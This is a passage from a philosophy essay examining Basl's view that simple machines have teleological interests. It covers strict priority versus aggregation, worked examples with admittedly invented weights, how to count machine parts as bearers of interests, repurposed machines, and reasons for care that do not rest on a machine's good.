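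Another objection is that some conflicts involve only teleo interests, such as the conflict between a parasitic plant and its host. Basl answers that these conflicts, like a lion hunting a zebra, raise no moral question until an agent can do something about them. Once an agent considers intervening, somebody's psychological interests will be at stake, and those take precedence. He admits that we can imagine an onlooker who hardly cares which of two chess computers wins, but says our situation is different because people run such matches for science and education.

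This answer doesn't settle cases where an agent's interests are at stake but favour neither side. Suppose a mechanic clearing out a farm has a little oil left and two abandoned pumps that will seize without it. She wants to empty the can and doesn't care where. If pumps matter for their own sake, she has a reason to find out which one would benefit more, and she can't learn that from her own preferences.

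Basl could say that inspecting the pumps would take a minute of her time, and that her time comes first. That is correct under his rule, but it means the pumps will almost never affect what she should do, because nearly every choice takes a moment of somebody's attention or has some small chance of affecting somebody's comfort. Giving psychological interests absolute precedence is therefore very close to ignoring machines.

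Finally, an opponent might deny that it is permissible for the biologists to cut down the trees, and accuse Basl of begging the question. He answers that every thought experiment begs the question and that he has little more to say to someone who disagrees so deeply about the value of research. This concedes too much, because a thought experiment can persuade if both sides accept its verdict before they see what follows from it.

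Some biocentrists might accept this one. Taylor seems the least likely to, since *Species Equality and Moral Theory* attributes to him the conclusion that every species deserves equal concern and consideration. But in *Respect for Nature* he allows people to destroy some natural habitat for a library or museum, provided they do as little harm as possible and make up for it afterwards. He might let the biologists fell the trees and then ask them to restore a forest elsewhere. Even if the experiment is permissible, they may still owe something for it. It is hard to imagine what making up for scrapped thermostats would involve.

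### Strict priority or a small weight

Basl's rule is a form of strict priority, which means that no number of lesser interests can outweigh a single greater one. The alternative is to give each lesser interest a small weight and add the weights, so that enough lesser interests together will outweigh a greater one.

Strict priority is very attractive in some cases. If we can either save a person's life or cure any number of mild headaches, it seems that we should save the life. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, considers a principle that would explain this judgment, on which no number of benefits to others can outweigh a benefit to one individual if each of them is tiny in comparison. The principle would also mean that no number of shrimp could outweigh one human life, if a shrimp's life can go only very slightly well or badly.

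Lohmar rejects the principle by imagining a species whose lives can go so much better than ours that our greatest benefits are tiny compared with theirs. The principle implies that we should save one of these creatures rather than any number of human beings. To show how implausible this is, he describes a choice between helping one creature and helping a billion people, where the creature would gain a million times as much as each person. Helping the people would do about a thousand times as much good in total, but the principle still favours the creature. Lohmar adds that we should be suspicious of rules that give us absolute priority over lesser creatures, because such rules suit us.

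This is a strong argument against basing strict priority on size alone. It is weaker against Basl, who can say that psychological and teleo interests differ in kind, since the imaginary creatures have more of what we have and a thermostat has none of it. But if some creature had interests of a kind as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a thermostat's, few people would agree that human lives could never count against its whims. Basl therefore needs to explain why having attitudes is the one difference that justifies absolute priority. He later gives a reason, that a good without attitudes has no moral weight at all.

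Strict priority is also awkward for biocentrists who want to protect forests. Carter quotes Attfield's rule that sophisticated capacities such as autonomy take precedence over simpler ones, but only where both are at stake. Carter objects that this could favour adding more and more people, each with barely developed capacities, at the expense of other species. He proposes instead that we trade values off against one another, using the *indifference curves* that economists draw through combinations of goods a person finds equally desirable. Someone might accept the loss of a few trees for a hospital but demand much more in return for the last trees in a valley. This seems more sensible for woodland than either strict priority or a fixed price per tree. It offers less to thermostats, since hardly anyone thinks they become more valuable in themselves as they become scarce.

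### An example with invented figures

Suppose, using made-up figures, that one person's interest in avoiding a week of flu counts as 1 and each working thermostat's interest in not being scrapped counts as a millionth. Scrapping ten million thermostats then frustrates interests worth 10 in total. If interests are added together, the thermostats outweigh the week of flu by ten to one, and any number of thermostats over a million would be enough to outweigh it. If the person's interest has strict priority, it outweighs the thermostats' interests however many thermostats there are.

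The millionth could represent how little welfare a machine can have, or how little each unit of that welfare counts. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* uses the term *status-adjusted welfare* for welfare weighted by the moral status of the animal that has it. Singer's view rules out this weighting because he thinks a unit of welfare counts equally whoever has it, while Kagan thinks it counts for more in a being of higher status. If a thermostat could fare only a thousandth as well or badly as a person, and each unit of its welfare counted for only a thousandth as much, its interest would count for a millionth as much as a person's.

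Even if we add up the machines' interests, the example gives little reason to object to ordinary recycling, because the number of people who benefit usually rises with the number of machines. If ten million households each replace one thermostat, each household's gain only has to match the harm of about 0.6 seconds of flu, a millionth of a week. A slightly warmer bedroom would easily be enough. Adding up interests rules out scrapping only when it destroys a great many machines for very little human benefit, for example if a film director crushed ten million working thermostats for one shot. So Basl's practical advice is mostly right even if his rule of strict priority is wrong.

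We might also be unsure whether a thermostat's good counts at all. One way to allow for this is to multiply by the probability that it does:

expected weight = number of machines × weight of each × probability that their good counts

| Probability that a thermostat's good counts | Expected weight of ten million thermostats | Number needed to equal one week of flu |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1 million |
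| 10% | 1 | 10 million |
| 1% | 0.1 | 100 million |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 10 billion |

The same method gives insects far more total moral weight than humans. Reducing Suffering's *Bacteria, Plants, and Graded Sentience* supposes a 40% chance that insects are sentient and a 50% chance of giving them at least a tenth of a human's moral weight. Multiplying these figures gives each insect an expected weight of at least a fiftieth of a human's, and there are about 10<sup>18</sup> insects and 10<sup>10</sup> people.

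Biologists can revise the 40% in the insect calculation by studying insects' nerves and behaviour, but no experiment on a thermostat would show whether to enter 10% or a billionth in the table. The method shows what follows from a person's confidence that machines have moral claims, but doesn't justify that confidence.

Basl argues that even if current machines had feelings, we would be excused for ignoring them, because we have no way to find out what the machines enjoy or hate. That excuse doesn't extend to teleo interests, because if anything is good for a mower, we can look up what it is and how often the mower needs it in the owner's manual.

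### Acknowledging a claim and acting on it

Adding up small weights would be exhausting if we had to do it for everything with a good. Goodpaster dealt with a similar worry about plants in his 1978 paper by distinguishing *regulative* from *operative* consideration. A thing's considerability is operative for someone if she is psychologically and practically able to acknowledge it fully in what she does. It is regulative if there are good grounds for it, whether or not she can live by it. Everybody has to eat, so nobody can give operative consideration to every living thing, but Goodpaster thought every living thing could still deserve regulative consideration. He took this to call for sensitivity and awareness rather than self-sacrifice.

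If simple machines matter, a homeowner might likewise acknowledge that her boiler, kettle and door hinges each have a claim on her while doing very little about it. Consistent with this, Basl remarks in his notes that we need to consider a being's interests only where we expect to affect its welfare appreciably, and that what counts as a moral patient may depend partly on what agents like us are psychologically able to care about.

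Goodpaster's distinction helps with plants more than with machines, however. We don't act on the claims of plants because we would starve, but nobody would starve from oiling hinges. If the homeowner doesn't oil hers, it is probably because she sees no point in doing it for the hinges' sake, and the distinction doesn't excuse that. Scheessele's requirement of functional morality would excuse her, since hinges don't respond to moral considerations, but it has the weaknesses already described.

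### Is a car one thing or thousands?

To add up interests, we also need to know how many bearers of interests there are, and Basl's theory gives ends to a car's pump, valves and screws as well as to the car. Suppose a car has twenty thousand working parts, again an invented figure, and each bearer of interests counts as a millionth. It then takes a million scrapped cars to equal one week of flu if only whole cars are bearers, but only fifty if every part is a bearer.

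If we counted only complete machines, a car's parts would not add to its moral weight, but thermostats might not count either, since a thermostat is part of a heating system. We could instead give the whole car a fixed weight and divide it among the parts. A car would then not matter more just because its designer used four screws where two would do, but we would still have to choose whether to give the fixed weight to the thermostat, the heating system or the house.

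The question of how to count bearers of interests also arises for trees, but the organizational account provides a reason to count the tree, since it is roughly the system within which the parts maintain one another. That account provides the best way to count bearers, but it implies that a car contains none. The selection theory implies that cars have interests, but leaves the number of bearers unclear. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to add up the interests of machines. Strict priority for human interests avoids it, because the count never matters when the two conflict.

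### New uses for old machines

Suppose a farmer takes the engine from a wrecked car and uses it to drive a sawmill. If the engine's good depends on what its makers selected it for, he might be frustrating its ends whenever he cuts a plank. If it depends instead on what the engine is for now, he has given the engine a new good, and cutting planks serves that good.

According to the selection theory, which Basl and Sandler defend in *The good of non-sentient entities*, the engine's history determines its ends. The farmer can't change the part of that history that took place in the factory. But he also selected the engine because it could turn a blade, so it may now have a second end. The original end might persist or might lapse when he bolts the engine down.

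Both answers have odd consequences. If old ends persist, many machines have frustrated ends, including every typewriter kept as an ornament, and an owner who wanted to do right by a typewriter would have to type on it. If old ends lapse when an owner chooses a new use, he can never wrong a machine for long. A scrap dealer who buys a working mower for its steel has selected it for melting down, so melting it fulfils its end. Even if a machine's end changed only after the owner had physically altered it, the dealer could meet that condition by taking off the wheels.

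An oak's good doesn't change when somebody finds a new use for it. If a landowner starts using a wild oak as a windbreak, it still needs the same water and light, and felling it would be just as bad for it if he had decided to use it as firewood. A person's good can change when her aims change, as when a woman gives up the violin for medicine, but she changes those aims herself. Somebody else can replace the engine's good by changing his plans, so it is hard to regard that good as the engine's own. The case of new uses therefore gives some support to the derivativeness objection, at least for machines that do nothing to maintain themselves.

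### Reasons that don't depend on the machine's good

People have many reasons to treat machines carefully even if nothing is good or bad for the machines. Basl mentions that artifacts may be other people's property or valuable scientific achievements. A borrower should oil a neighbour's mower because it belongs to the neighbour, and that reason disappears if the neighbour says not to bother.

Waste is another reason to take care with machines. Making them uses metal, energy and labour, and throwing them away can do damage. Many old thermostats contain a glass bulb of mercury, which can poison people and wildlife if it leaks from a dump. That danger is a much better reason to be careful with ten million old thermostats than any good of their own, and it doesn't depend on invented weights.

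Some reasons not to damage a machine concern the character of the person who does it. Kant thought that wantonly destroying beautiful things in nature weakens a disposition that helps people to be moral. Similarly, we might worry about how a man who smashes appliances for fun would treat people or dogs. That worry may be why the last man in his warehouse bothers us, even though he has nobody left to mistreat.

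These reasons often support the same treatment that would be good for the machine, so they are easy to confuse with reasons based on its good. But they can also conflict with its good. A museum may stop a very old clock because running it would wear away gears that a master clockmaker cut by hand. Respect for his craft is then a reason to keep the clock from doing what he built it to do. Concern about waste can be a reason to melt down a working machine that nobody will use again, so that its copper can be reused.
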